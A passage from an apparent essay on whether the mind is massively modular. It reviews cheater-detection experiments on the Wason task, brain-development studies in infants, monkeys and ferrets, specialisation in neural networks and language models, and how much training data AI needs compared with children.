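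Cosmides tested whether an exchange just helps people to think logically by reversing the rule: "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Taken literally, only a tattooed man who doesn't eat cassava breaks this rule, so the logical choice is to check the tattooed man and the man eating something else. Someone looking for cheaters would check the other two, the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo. In two more experiments, 67% and 75% of students chose the cheater-detecting cards, which hardly anyone chooses for any other sort of rule. Only one student out of 48 gave the logical answer.

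This result depends on how people understood the rule. Cosmides suggested that they added the word "may", reading it as "a man with a tattoo *may* eat cassava". In a story where men have to earn their cassava, the only offence is then to eat it without a tattoo, and anyone who understood this would check the same two cards by ordinary reasoning. So the experiment shows that people use what they know about exchange to interpret a rule, but not that a special procedure then picks the cards. Cosmides attributed the interpretation to the specialised procedure as well, but admitted that she could not test this decisively, because nobody had a rival theory of interpretation precise enough to make different predictions.

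### Duties and facts

Many critics objected that the easy and difficult versions are different logical tasks. *A cheater-detection module?*, whose subtitle calls the evolutionary interpretation dubious, points out that people usually fail on rules of the form "If P, then Q" and succeed on rules of the form "If P, then must Q". People have to test whether a factual rule is true, but they take a duty for granted and check whether anyone has broken it, since a violation such as under-age drinking doesn't make the rule false.

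Fodor made a similar objection in 2000. In his view, a law about beer imposes a requirement on a certain group of people rather than asserting an "if-then" statement, so the obvious way to check it is to find the people in that group and see whether they have met the requirement. If he is right, people would be good at checking every sort of duty and would not need a module that deals only with cheating.

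The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed a version of this idea in 1985, and Cosmides had already tested it. They thought that people learn a general scheme for permission rules, in which anyone who takes a certain action must first satisfy a condition. Cosmides gave Stanford students the rule that anyone assigned to Grover High School must live in Grover City. In one story, Grover High was the better school and living in Grover City was a drawback. In the other, neither the school nor the town was better than the alternatives, and the rule only helped officials send each school the right number of teachers.

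Both stories describe a duty, but 75% of students solved the exchange version and 30% solved the other. With the cassava and tattoo rule, 80% solved the exchange version and 45% solved the other. The abstract rule in her earlier experiments also stated a duty, because it told a clerk how to mark students' documents, but only about a quarter of students solved it. People therefore don't reason well about every rule that states a duty, which is a good answer to the broadest form of the objection.

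However, the exchange version also suggested that someone had cheated on purpose, while the administrative version suggested a careless mistake. Students might have looked harder for violations when they had a culprit to suspect. The comparison also had only 20 students per story, so 45% means nine people.

### Whose side are you on?

In 1992 the German psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug separated the effect of understanding an exchange from the effect of looking for cheaters. One rule was that anyone who stays overnight in a mountain hut must bring a bundle of firewood from the valley. Some participants took the role of a guard checking for hikers who broke the rule. Others took the role of a visitor from another climbing club who only wanted to know whether the hut had such a rule. Both groups considered the same exchange, but the guards chose the correct cards much more often.

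They also used rules that either side could break. Suppose a company's rule is that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. People who took the employee's side mostly checked those who had worked at the weekend and those who hadn't had a day off. People who took the employer's side mostly checked those who had taken a day off and those who hadn't worked at the weekend. Each group mostly checked the cases in which its own side might have been cheated. Both groups were given the same rule in the same words, so logic alone can't explain the difference.

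In 2010, Cosmides, Clark Barrett and Tooby reused the school rule to study intention. They kept the rule and the benefit the same, and varied whether potential rule-breakers would be acting deliberately, whether breaking the rule would help them, and whether they were in a position to break it. Performance fell when any of these was missing. This design addresses the weakness in the 1989 stories, because the duty stayed the same while the prospects for cheating changed. A theory that people are good at checking duties in general doesn't predict that drop.

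These experiments are good evidence that people pay close attention to cheating. They are weaker evidence for a separate mechanism for detecting it, because a general reasoner who knew what employers and employees want could also work out who had a motive to cheat. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that people detect cheaters without using general reasoning.

*Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* describes an experiment in which people solved the card puzzles while a second task burdened their memory. They got worse at other rules but not at exchange rules. People with lower general cognitive ability also did as well on exchange rules as everyone else. These results suggest that detecting cheaters takes little effort, as one would expect of a module. But practice can also reduce the effort a task takes, as when an adult reads a street sign while thinking about something else.

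### Sperber's broken machine

Sperber named massive modularity, but he became one of the main critics of this evidence for it. In 1995 he and the psychologists Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that the puzzle mostly measures how people understand the rule. When people hear a statement, they draw conclusions from it and stop once they find something worth knowing. Wason's rule brings to mind cards with an A and a 4, so people choose those. If the situation makes an exception easy to imagine and important to know about, people think of the exception and choose the cards that could reveal it.

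On this account, it should be possible to make the puzzle easy even when the rule has nothing to do with cheating or duty. Sperber and his colleagues described a machine that prints cards and is supposed to put an E on the back of every card with a 6 on the front. It goes wrong and prints an A on the back of some of them instead. An engineer repairs it and announces that if a card has a 6 on the front, it has an E on the back. People choose which cards to turn over to see whether he is right. More than half chose the 6 and the A, the correct answer. The rule was a factual one about letters and numbers, like the ones that almost everybody gets wrong, but people knew from the story exactly what sort of mistake to look for.

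Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that relevance alone couldn't account for several effects that the evolutionary theories had predicted. They defended two specialised systems, one for social exchange and the other for managing hazards. People are also good at checking precautions, such as a rule that anyone who works with a dangerous gas must wear a mask. The social exchange system couldn't explain this, because a worker without a mask is in danger but hasn't cheated anyone.

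People reason well about hazards and broken machines as well as cheating, so a cheater-detection module is a less obvious explanation than it would be if they reasoned well only about cheating. One can either propose a new module for each success, which makes the theory less economical, or look for something the successes have in common. Sperber's explanation, based on relevance, covers all three, but it is rather flexible, because it is much easier to say afterwards that an exception was relevant than to predict how relevant it will be.

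### The patient who missed the cheaters

Healthy people do equally well on exchange rules and precautions, so their scores can't show whether one system handles both, but the scores of people with brain damage might. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues, including Cosmides and Tooby, reported on R.M., a man with extensive damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion and social behaviour. They gave him many card puzzles of both sorts, with matching wording. Healthy volunteers solved about 70% of each sort. R.M. also solved 70% of the precaution puzzles, but only 39% of the exchange puzzles.

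R.M.'s result is better evidence for separate mechanisms than a content effect is. A single mechanism could easily handle beer and ages better than letters and numbers. But R.M. had trouble with only one of two tasks that other people found equally hard, and general damage to his logic, attention or understanding of "if" should have made him worse at both. The difference between duties and facts can't explain the result either, because both tasks used rules about duties. Two other patients, whose brain damage partly overlapped with his, did well on both tasks.

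Still, R.M. was one man with a large injury. Equally difficult tasks can make different demands. Reasoning about exchange rules may depend more on imagining what other people want, and R.M. may have lost some of that ability. A second patient with the opposite pattern, who could detect cheaters but not careless workers, would make this explanation less likely. Samuels's library model, in which one reasoner draws on many bodies of knowledge, could also fit the result if the injury destroyed knowledge about exchange but spared the reasoner.

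Nor can an injury in adulthood show where an ability came from. Brain damage can destroy learned skills too, including reading. R.M. therefore supports functional specialisation in the adult brain more than he supports an innate module. (How learning could produce specialised brain regions is a separate question.)

### Giving the puzzle to language models

Cosmides acknowledged in 1989 that her experiments didn't test where people's ability to reason about social exchange came from. But she argued that anyone who attributed it to general learning had to specify a general procedure that could produce it from ordinary modern experience. She said that no existing theory did this, so the claim that general learning was responsible couldn't be tested.

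Language models are at least a fully specified general procedure, although they learn from text instead of experience. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether such models have the same difficulties with logic as people. The first version covered only one model. The revised version, published in a journal in 2024, covered five models and nearly a thousand people in Britain.

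There were three tasks. The easiest was to complete a comparison such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", where the logical answer may contradict common knowledge. Another was to judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. The third was Wason's puzzle, with 12 realistic rules, 12 arbitrary ones and 12 made of nonsense words. One realistic rule was that children playing games must have finished their homework, and one arbitrary rule was that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, which makes six possible pairs, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

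Because a model might remember the answers to the classic puzzles from books and websites, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new ones. They also checked that the models were about equally good at telling which cards fitted each half of a rule, whether the rule was realistic or arbitrary. Without this check, a model's failure on an arbitrary rule might have shown only that it didn't recognise "crises" as a plural. The models had probably still seen the general form of the puzzle many times. But a model that had learned the method from a textbook could apply it to arbitrary rules too, so this familiarity wouldn't by itself explain why realistic rules were easier.

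All five models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The advantage was statistically clear for three (Chinchilla, the larger PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5) and borderline for the other two. The puzzle was so hard for people that overall they did no better than guessing, even when the researchers offered a second group a bonus for the right answer. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on it, did better than chance, and only with realistic rules.

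The models' mistakes were less like people's. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, as they do with A and 4. The models made this mistake less often, and more often chose a card the rule didn't apply to, like the T in the first example. Some models also did nearly as well with nonsense rules as with realistic ones. Part of the difference in mistakes may come from the scoring, which compared the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer. When the researchers compared them in another way, some models' errors looked more human.

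The models resembled people more closely on the other tasks. Both tended to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was believable. They also tended to get the same arguments wrong, and the models were less confident about problems that took people longer. On Wason's puzzle, the models' confidence had no such connection with people's response times.

The experiment also did not test cheater detection. Only a few of the realistic rules, such as the one about homework, offered a benefit in return for meeting a requirement. Others were that skydivers must have a parachute, that meat must not be past its date, and that flowers must be fertilised. None was reversed, as Cosmides's rule about tattooed men was, so the cheater-detecting answer never differed from the logical one. Like people, the models did better on sensible rules than on arbitrary ones, which is the effect Cosmides started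 from. These results don't show whether the models would also match the more unusual pattern she found in her students.

Developers built nothing about cheating, duties or parachutes into these models, yet the models still reasoned better about realistic rules. A content effect alone therefore isn't evidence that a mind has an innate module for the content. These models are now several generations old, and developers have since trained language models heavily on mathematics and logic. A newer model might solve every version of the puzzle and so show no content effect, but that wouldn't change what the older results showed about the argument for a module.

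The language models' results don't show that people learn to detect cheaters in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have copied the reasoning habits of the people who wrote their training text, in which case an evolved human module could have shaped the text and, through it, the models. Or people and models may both have adapted to a world in which familiar, believable things are usually true, so that relying on content usually works. The researchers suggest changing the training data to see which of its features matter. One could, for example, remove stories about cheats and broken bargains and then test the model on exchange rules. If it still looked for cheaters, it would be hard to argue that it had copied the habit from descriptions of people doing so.

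The answer matters less for AI, because even if Cosmides was right that every human is born with a cheater-detection module, engineers could still train a general network to detect cheaters from examples. They already train networks to play chess without knowing how a grandmaster's brain does it. To support Tooby's claim that there can be no master algorithm, her experiments would have to show that a general learner can't acquire the skill, but they tested people who already had it.

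## Can specialised parts arise through learning alone?

Brain injuries like R.M.'s can show that an adult has a specialised part, but not how that part arose. Two small regions on the underside of the brain illustrate this problem. One, usually larger on the right side, responds more strongly to faces than to anything else, and the other, usually on the left, responds to written words.

The usual evidence for a module is equally good for the brain's face area and its reading area. Each is in nearly the same place in almost everyone and responds strongly to one kind of picture, and damage to either can take away one skill and little else. But writing is too recent for natural selection to have built a brain region for reading, so this evidence can't prove that the face area is innate.

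Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues confirmed in 2010 that the reading area develops with practice. They scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better someone could read, the more strongly the area responded to written words, even in people who had learned late.

It is harder to explain why a learned skill ends up in the same place in different people. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The long-distance connections in each child's brain at five predicted where the reading area would appear. So the brain seems to have wiring that suits one spot to reading before a child learns to read, presumably because the same wiring is useful for seeing fine detail or for linking sight to speech. Innate structure can therefore determine where a skill develops even when the skill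 itself is learned.

Natural selection had time to produce a face area, since primates have been recognising each other for millions of years. To find out whether it did, researchers have to look at brains early in life or change what a young animal sees.

### Monkeys raised without faces

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, describe three macaques raised without seeing a face. Their human carers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys, which the three could still hear and smell. Isolation can harm young monkeys in many ways, so the carers played with them several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogates.

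The researchers scanned these monkeys and four normally raised ones while they looked at pictures. By 200 days of age, the normally raised monkeys had several clear patches that responded more to faces than to objects. In the other three, these responses were weak, inconsistent or absent. The rest of their visual system looked normal. They had body and scene regions in the usual places, though their hand regions were larger than usual, averaging 311 cubic millimetres compared with 202.

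Arcaro and colleagues think a general process could produce all this. A newborn macaque's visual system already forms a rough map, with different parts handling the centre and the edges of the view. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces keep activating the part that handles the centre, and ordinary learning gradually specialises it. In a later review, *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network* (2019), Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone argue that the face network develops by the same rules as the rest of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

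A defender of modules can reply that an innate system for learning faces would still need exposure to faces, just as Carruthers's language module needs exposure to words. The experiment rules out a face area that develops regardless of what the animal sees, but not an innate system that needs the right input to develop. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the three monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after the animals joined other monkeys. This could mean that the period for learning about faces is limited, or that the monkeys had developed different habits of looking.

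The evidence on whether monkeys learn to prefer looking at faces is mixed. The normally raised monkeys preferred faces before they had face patches, while the deprived ones did not, which suggests that the preference is learned. But *Face processing in animal models* cites an experiment in which Japanese macaques spent several months without seeing faces and still preferred them. If the preference is innate, natural selection may have contributed only a tendency to look at faces, which is much less than a built-in face recogniser, and learning could have produced the face patches.

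### Faces in the first months of life

The best evidence for the other side comes from human infants. For years, brain scans of children suggested that the face area took until adolescence to mature. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, a 2017 study of six infants, found no region that responded more to faces than to objects.

The 2017 study's scans might have been at fault, because babies wriggle and can't follow instructions. *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) used a new cradle-shaped scanning coil. The team recruited 87 infants and got usable data from 52, aged two to nine months. The main analysis covered about 20 of the infants scanned with the new coil. In these infants, the face area responded more to videos of faces than to videos of bodies, objects or scenes. Two other regions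 showed similar preferences for scenes and bodies. Scans of other infants with the older equipment showed no such preferences, so the 2017 study had probably missed them.

Kosakowski and colleagues found that the face area in infants responded most to faces, even though their videos of objects and the swirling colours they showed between videos contained more of the simple features found in faces, such as curves and coarse patches of light and dark. This suggests that the area was not responding to those features alone. The evidence for scenes is weaker, because the scene area responded about as strongly to the swirling colours as to scenes. Four other regions that are selective in adults were not clearly selective in the infants.

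*Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which uses a combined sample of 65 infants, again suggests that face-selective responses start early. Scalp electrode recordings suggest a slightly later start. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* reports face responses only after about four months, and none in the 17 youngest infants, who were three to four months old.

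These results make it unlikely that the face area needs years of practice, but they can't show that it needs none. By two months, a baby awake for eight hours a day has spent nearly 500 hours looking at things, and faces are among the things babies see most. Researchers can rule out some kinds of experience, though. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports that scene regions already respond selectively to scenes in infants of two to nine months, before they can find their own way around, so babies don't need to practise navigating to develop these regions.

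The studies of monkeys and infants are consistent with a system that learns about faces very quickly because it starts with suitable wiring and perhaps a tendency to look at faces. They don't show how much of that wiring is specifically for faces.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Researchers can also test how a piece of cortex develops when it receives different input. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex then developed in some ways like visual cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that cells there responded to lines at particular angles and were grouped by the angle they responded to most.

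That left open whether the animals experienced a light as something seen or something heard. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur answered this in 2000 by rewiring only one side of the brain, so that each animal could also see normally with the other. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the ferrets learned to go one way when they saw a light with the normal side and the opposite way when they heard a sound. When the experimenters then showed a light that only the rewired side could process, the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. They stopped responding this way after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, as *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) notes, so the response depended on that tissue.

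Ferrets that saw using rewired auditory cortex could tell fine stripes from coarse ones, but their vision was less sharp than normal. Sur, who led the research, told MIT News that input from the environment does not "write on a blank slate".

In *The Slate's Last Stand*, a chapter of *The Blank Slate*, Pinker (2002) called the ferrets "the most amazing plasticity of all" but argued that their brains had changed less than it seemed. The new input from the eyes adjusted the strength of connections in the auditory cortex but left its basic wiring alone. The cortex's map of the visual world was much more precise from left to right than up and down, because the left-right direction ran along the line that normally sorts sounds by pitch, where incoming fibres are carefully ordered. The fibres were not ordered this way in the other direction. Pinker also suggested that hearing and vision need similar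 calculations, so a cell that normally detects a rising note might detect a slanting line when it receives input from the eye.

He explained other famous cases in the same way. People who have been blind from early childhood depend on their visual cortex to read Braille. *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (Laurence and Margolis, 2015) describes an experiment in which magnetic pulses that disrupted the visual cortex made it hard for blind readers to identify Braille letters but had no effect on sighted people doing similar tasks by touch. Pinker thought that moving a fingertip over dots was enough like moving the eyes over a page for the same tissue to suit both.

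Pinker's reply is a good argument against the idea that brain tissue can become anything, but it is less helpful to massive modularity. It defends innate structure in the cortex by treating that structure as less specialised. If the auditory cortex can process visual input because every sensory area performs much the same operations on whatever it receives, those operations are domain-general.

Pinker had other arguments that don't have this problem. The primary visual cortex is only one of about fifty areas involved in vision, so even if input shaped it completely, the connections among the others would still need explaining. Brain activity can also shape the brain without any learning about the world. In unborn cats, for example, waves of activity sweep across the retina before the eyes work, and the brain may use them to sort out which fibres come from neighbouring points. Pinker compared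 this to a cable installer who sends a test tone down a wire to find out where it goes. Most importantly, he pointed out that evolutionary psychologists often write about fear, sex and aggression, which depend largely on structures beneath the cortex that the ferret experiments didn't test.

The case of a child known as EB is harder to reconcile with modules that have fixed locations. When he was two and a half, surgeons removed the left half of his cerebrum, which normally handles most language. Laurence and Margolis report that he recovered much of his language within about two years and that it was normal in most respects at 14. Pinker's answer to such cases was that genes might specify a language system without specifying its location, just as a computer can store the same file in different parts of its memory. That is possible, but then neither a constant location nor a change of location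 counts against an innate module, so the evidence for one has to come from something other than location.

### Networks that specialise during training

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test because their makers know what they built in. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to identify people's faces, name kinds of objects, or do both. Networks trained on only one of these tasks did poorly at the other, a result that *A tale of two lexica* also reports. Features that distinguish a chair from a dog evidently don't help much in telling two people apart.

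The network trained to recognise both faces and objects did well on both. Its layout set aside no units for either task. To find out whether specialised units had formed during training, the researchers switched off different groups of units and measured how much performance fell. In the later layers, switching off the units most important for faces greatly reduced the network's ability to identify faces but had much less effect on objects. Switching off the units most important for objects did the reverse. A neurologist who saw this pattern in patients would infer two separate systems. The early layers, which process edges and textures, served both tasks. The network also partly separated other kinds of picture, including food, from objects.

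A general learning procedure can produce a face system because separating face recognition from object recognition reduces its errors. Brains might have separate systems for the same reason, whether natural selection or learning separated them. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) examines the human tendency to see faces in things like sockets and clouds. Networks trained to name objects as well as recognise faces responded to such pictures more like people do, so this tendency may also be a by-product of learning several tasks with one system.

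However, a selective unit doesn't always arise because a task requires it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from a network's training data. Some of its units still came to prefer faces, though less exclusively than usual. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective units in an untrained network with random weights. When thousands of units combine features in different ways, some will respond to faces by chance. A selective response to faces in a baby's brain scan therefore doesn't prove that evolution designed the region for faces, or even that the baby can use it to recognise anyone.

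Pinker also objected to networks of this kind. In his 2002 chapter he accused their makers of cooking "stone soup", after the story of a tramp who claims to make soup from a stone but keeps asking for extra ingredients. He argued that simple networks couldn't deal with sentences. They confused "cats chase mice" with "mice chase cats", and they produced past tenses like "freezled" for invented verbs like "frilg". Researchers got better results by adding special parts for verb phrases or suffixes, but in doing so they supplied the specialised structure they claimed to do without.

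Pinker's complaint was fair about many models of the time. Transformers contain more machinery than the networks he criticised, and their scoring of earlier words helps them keep track of who chased whom, so he was right that a uniform network of connections wasn't enough. But the extra machinery didn't have to be as specialised as he thought. A transformer has no part built for verbs, yet current language models can easily put an invented verb like "frilg" into the past tense. Image networks also have some built-in assumptions about pictures, but none specific to faces.

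### Language units in language models

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its response to sentences with its response to strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues did the same with 18 language models. They picked out the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text, then set those units' output to zero.

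Switching off about 1% or less of the models' units badly damaged their performance on tests of grammar and comprehension when those were language units, but did little harm when the same number were chosen at random. The language units also predicted activity in the language areas of human brains better than random units did.

The researchers next looked for units that specialised in difficult reasoning or in understanding other people's thoughts, again using comparisons psychologists had designed for people. They found such units in some models but not others. If training always produced the same set of faculties, the results should have been more consistent across models.

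The language units are harder to identify as a language module than the language areas of the human brain. Some patients with severe damage to those areas can still play chess or do arithmetic, which suggests that human thought can carry on without language. A text-only model receives every problem and gives every answer in words, so damage to its language units will harm almost anything it does. To find out whether its reasoning survives, researchers would need a way to give it a problem and read its answer without using those units.

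More recent work has looked for smaller divisions within language. In late 2025, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues tested seven models on 67 features of English grammar and found that different kinds of agreement, such as those in "the dogs bark" and "these dogs", relied on overlapping sets of units. Training apparently produced something close to a grammarian's category of agreement, which nobody had given the models.

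### Do a model's "experts" correspond to human faculties?

Many large language models have a design called mixture of experts, which sounds like Tooby's collection of idiot savants. In an ordinary transformer, every word passes through all the weights in each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer consists of several alternative sub-networks, the experts. A small network called a router scores them for each word and uses only the best few. With two experts per word,

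output = *g*₁ × output of expert 1 + *g*₂ × output of expert 2

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are weights that add up to 1. If the router's scores for the two are 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The purpose is to save compute. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two for each word. It has about 47 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion of them at a time.

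The experts start with random weights and learn alongside the router, without anyone assigning them subjects. Mistral's researchers found hardly any difference between the experts Mixtral used for biology papers and those it used for philosophy papers. The choice depended more on the form of the words. For instance, the word "self" in computer code tended to go to the same experts each time, as did the indentation at the start of a line. A word can also go to a different pair of experts in every layer, so no single part of the model handles philosophy.

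Developers usually train the router to spread work evenly, since an idle expert wastes memory. This makes it less likely that one expert will handle a whole subject. Experts specialise more in other designs. OLMoE, a 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 smaller experts in each layer and uses eight at a time. Some of its experts handled far more than an even share of scientific papers or computer code.

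Engineers can push experts towards human faculties. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues divided a model's layers into four experts and used a small set of examples to start each one off on language, logic, social reasoning or general knowledge. After further training, removing an expert mainly harmed performance on the tasks that matched it, and the model did better on reasoning tests than comparable models without the division. This modestly supports the modular approach. The researchers chose the divisions, as Tooby would have recommended, but the experts all learned their specialities by the same general method.

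### Cannell's universal learning machine

The most ambitious alternative to massive modularity is that nearly all of the mind's specialised parts are learned. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell set out this view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He said it combined other people's ideas, going back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the cortex has much the same structure throughout.

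On Cannell's account, genes provide the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else. The cortex does most of the learning, while the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control which areas exchange information. He argued that long-lived animals with large brains gain most from learning, whereas small, short-lived ones have to rely more on built-in circuits. His evidence included the ferrets, blind people who learn to "see" with a device that stimulates the tongue, and blind people who find their way by clicking and listening for echoes, which they process largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

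Cannell also used the hypothesis to make predictions about AI, at a time when most networks still did only one job. He wrote that simple designs combined with general learning were "a path (and perhaps the only viable path)" to general AI, that the right amount of built-in knowledge was "just a little", and that what a system learned would depend mainly on its data. These predictions proved far more accurate than Tooby's iron law of the same year. Cannell was less accurate in expecting the winning design to closely resemble the brain. The design of transformers draws little on the basal ganglia, though both select which information to pass on.

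The success of language models can't confirm Cannell's theory of the brain. One reader of his essay complained that whenever a technique becomes popular in AI, someone announces that this is how the brain works. The reader also pointed out that brain regions have the same jobs in different people, and that many young mammals can do complicated things straight after birth. Cannell replied that damaging a computer's hardware also damages whatever software is running on it, so evidence from brain injuries doesn't favour either theory. That is right, but it doesn't explain what newborn animals can do. He attributed their abilities mainly to older parts of the brain, conceding a good deal of innate specialisation outside the cortex.

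### Twins and poisoned water

Behaviour genetics raises a different problem for Cannell, who estimated that the adult mind was 99.999% "a cultural/memetic construct". Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so researchers can estimate how far genetic differences account for differences in a trait:

heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

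If the correlations are 0.70 for identical twins and 0.45 for fraternal twins, the heritability is about 0.5. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies and found an average heritability of 49% across thousands of traits, including many psychological ones. Pinker mentions a pair of identical twins who grew up apart and both liked to keep rubber bands around their wrists and pretend to sneeze in crowded lifts. Those shared habits could be a coincidence, but the 49% average is hard to reconcile with the idea that genes hardly affect the mind.

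The heritability of a trait isn't evidence for modules, because heritability measures differences between people, and genes could produce those differences by making one person's general learner faster, more cautious or more easily bored than another's. Low heritability doesn't mean that a trait is learned, either. For example, the number of fingers a person has shows low heritability because nearly everyone is born with ten and most of the variation comes from accidents.

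Evolved motivation more directly challenges the idea that specialised parts can arise through learning alone. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water, and every lick set off a light and a noise. Some of the rats then became ill, while others got an electric shock. The ill rats later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite. Animals can also learn to avoid a food that makes them sick hours later, although they usually learn to connect two events only when one closely follows the other. A learner without expectations about food and illness should have connected the flavour, light and noise with both illness and shock. Natural selection seems to have predisposed rats to connect illness with what they eat or drink.

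Cannell's theory allows for innate rewards, such as a baby's liking for certain tastes, but it is hard to see how genes could use rewards to make people care about more complicated things, such as their friends. Each brain learns its own way of representing a friend, so genes can't specify which brain cells to reward. Cannell has suggested that something like imprinting solves this problem. A duckling has a crude innate idea of a mother as something large that moves nearby, and uses it to find the real one and learn the details. If human affection works this way, there may be many such crude guides, each fitted to one adaptive problem. The general learner would then be surrounded by specialised systems that determine what it values, which would partly resemble the mind that Cosmides and Tooby described.

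### Modules without a designer

Learned specialisation supports the least disputed claim, that capable minds have specialised parts. Pinker and Tooby had good reason to think that different problems often need different machinery, and the network that separated faces from objects is a clear example. It is therefore a mistake to expect a general learner to remain undifferentiated.

Massive modularity counts against general-purpose AI only if the specialised parts can't be learned, but reading shows that some of them can. The example also removes a common reason for thinking that natural selection, or an engineer, must have designed each part.

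The case for innate specialisation is strongest for what animals want, fear and pay attention to, and for the rough wiring that lets them learn quickly. It is weaker for the mature skills of the cortex. Similarly, engineers training a model have to choose its rewards and much of the data it learns from, but they don't have to decide in advance which of its units will recognise a face.

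## Does AI's need for so much training data support built-in knowledge?

A network can develop specialised parts by learning alone, but it usually needs far more examples than a child does. On Aaronson's blog, Pinker compared GPT-3's training text to 10,000 years of speech, against three years for a child. His figure roughly matches the half a trillion words he mentioned, which would take about 9,500 years to say at 100 words a minute without a pause. But he probably overstated the amount of text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word each, so the text would take about 4,300 years to say at the same rate.

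It is fairer to count the words that children hear. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites estimates that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. GPT-3's training text was about 4,500 times as long. Alibaba reported that its Qwen3 models of 2025 trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 119 languages, roughly half a million times what a five-year-old has heard. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish figures for their best models.

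These ratios exaggerate how much text a network needs to learn a language. A five-year-old can't write software or explain contract law, and much of a model's training text teaches it things like that. To find out how much data a network needs to match a child's abilities, researchers have to train it on the amount a child gets.

### What could explain the gap?

Children may need less data than AI because they start with innate knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what a child hears fits infinitely many grammars, so a child who settles on the right one must have ruled out most of the others from the start. Children may also get richer input. A toddler who hears the word "ball" can often see the ball, throw it, and hear her father respond. Or the brain may be a better general learner that gets more out of each example in any subject. More than one of these explanations could be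 true, but only innate knowledge would support Cosmides and Tooby's picture of the mind.

The failure of today's networks to learn from as little data as children doesn't show whether they lack innate knowledge, richer input or a better general learning method, but experiments could. If a network with no built-in grammar mastered English grammar from 50 million words, innate grammar would be unnecessary. If it failed with text alone but succeeded once it could also see and take part in conversations, the richer input would explain the difference. If a new training method greatly reduced the data needed for grammar, vision and chess alike, a better general method would be a more plausible explanation. Innate knowledge would have the strongest support if networks matched children only when engineers built in knowledge of the subject.

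Children who lack some kinds of input also provide evidence. Blind children learn to talk, so sight can't be essential to learning language. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia, which found that adults seldom speak directly to young children, who learn the language anyway. But if Pinker is right that the hearing children of deaf parents don't learn speech from television, children at least need to be around people who are talking.

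### Learning grammar from 10 million words

In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. At the rate above, a child hears 10 million words in a year and 100 million by the age of ten. The 100-million-word dataset that the organisers provide includes 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). Entrants can also assemble their own dataset.

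The best-known grammar test in the contest has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The cats by the door are asleep" and "The cats by the door is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%. In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. The model had no built-in grammar, so a general learner can evidently learn a lot of grammar from a year's worth of words.

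Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who moved the first one would get "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Chomsky's followers argue that children hear too few sentences of this kind to learn the right rule. Networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children failed to learn the rule. On a newer test of such constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall but did little better than guessing on questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

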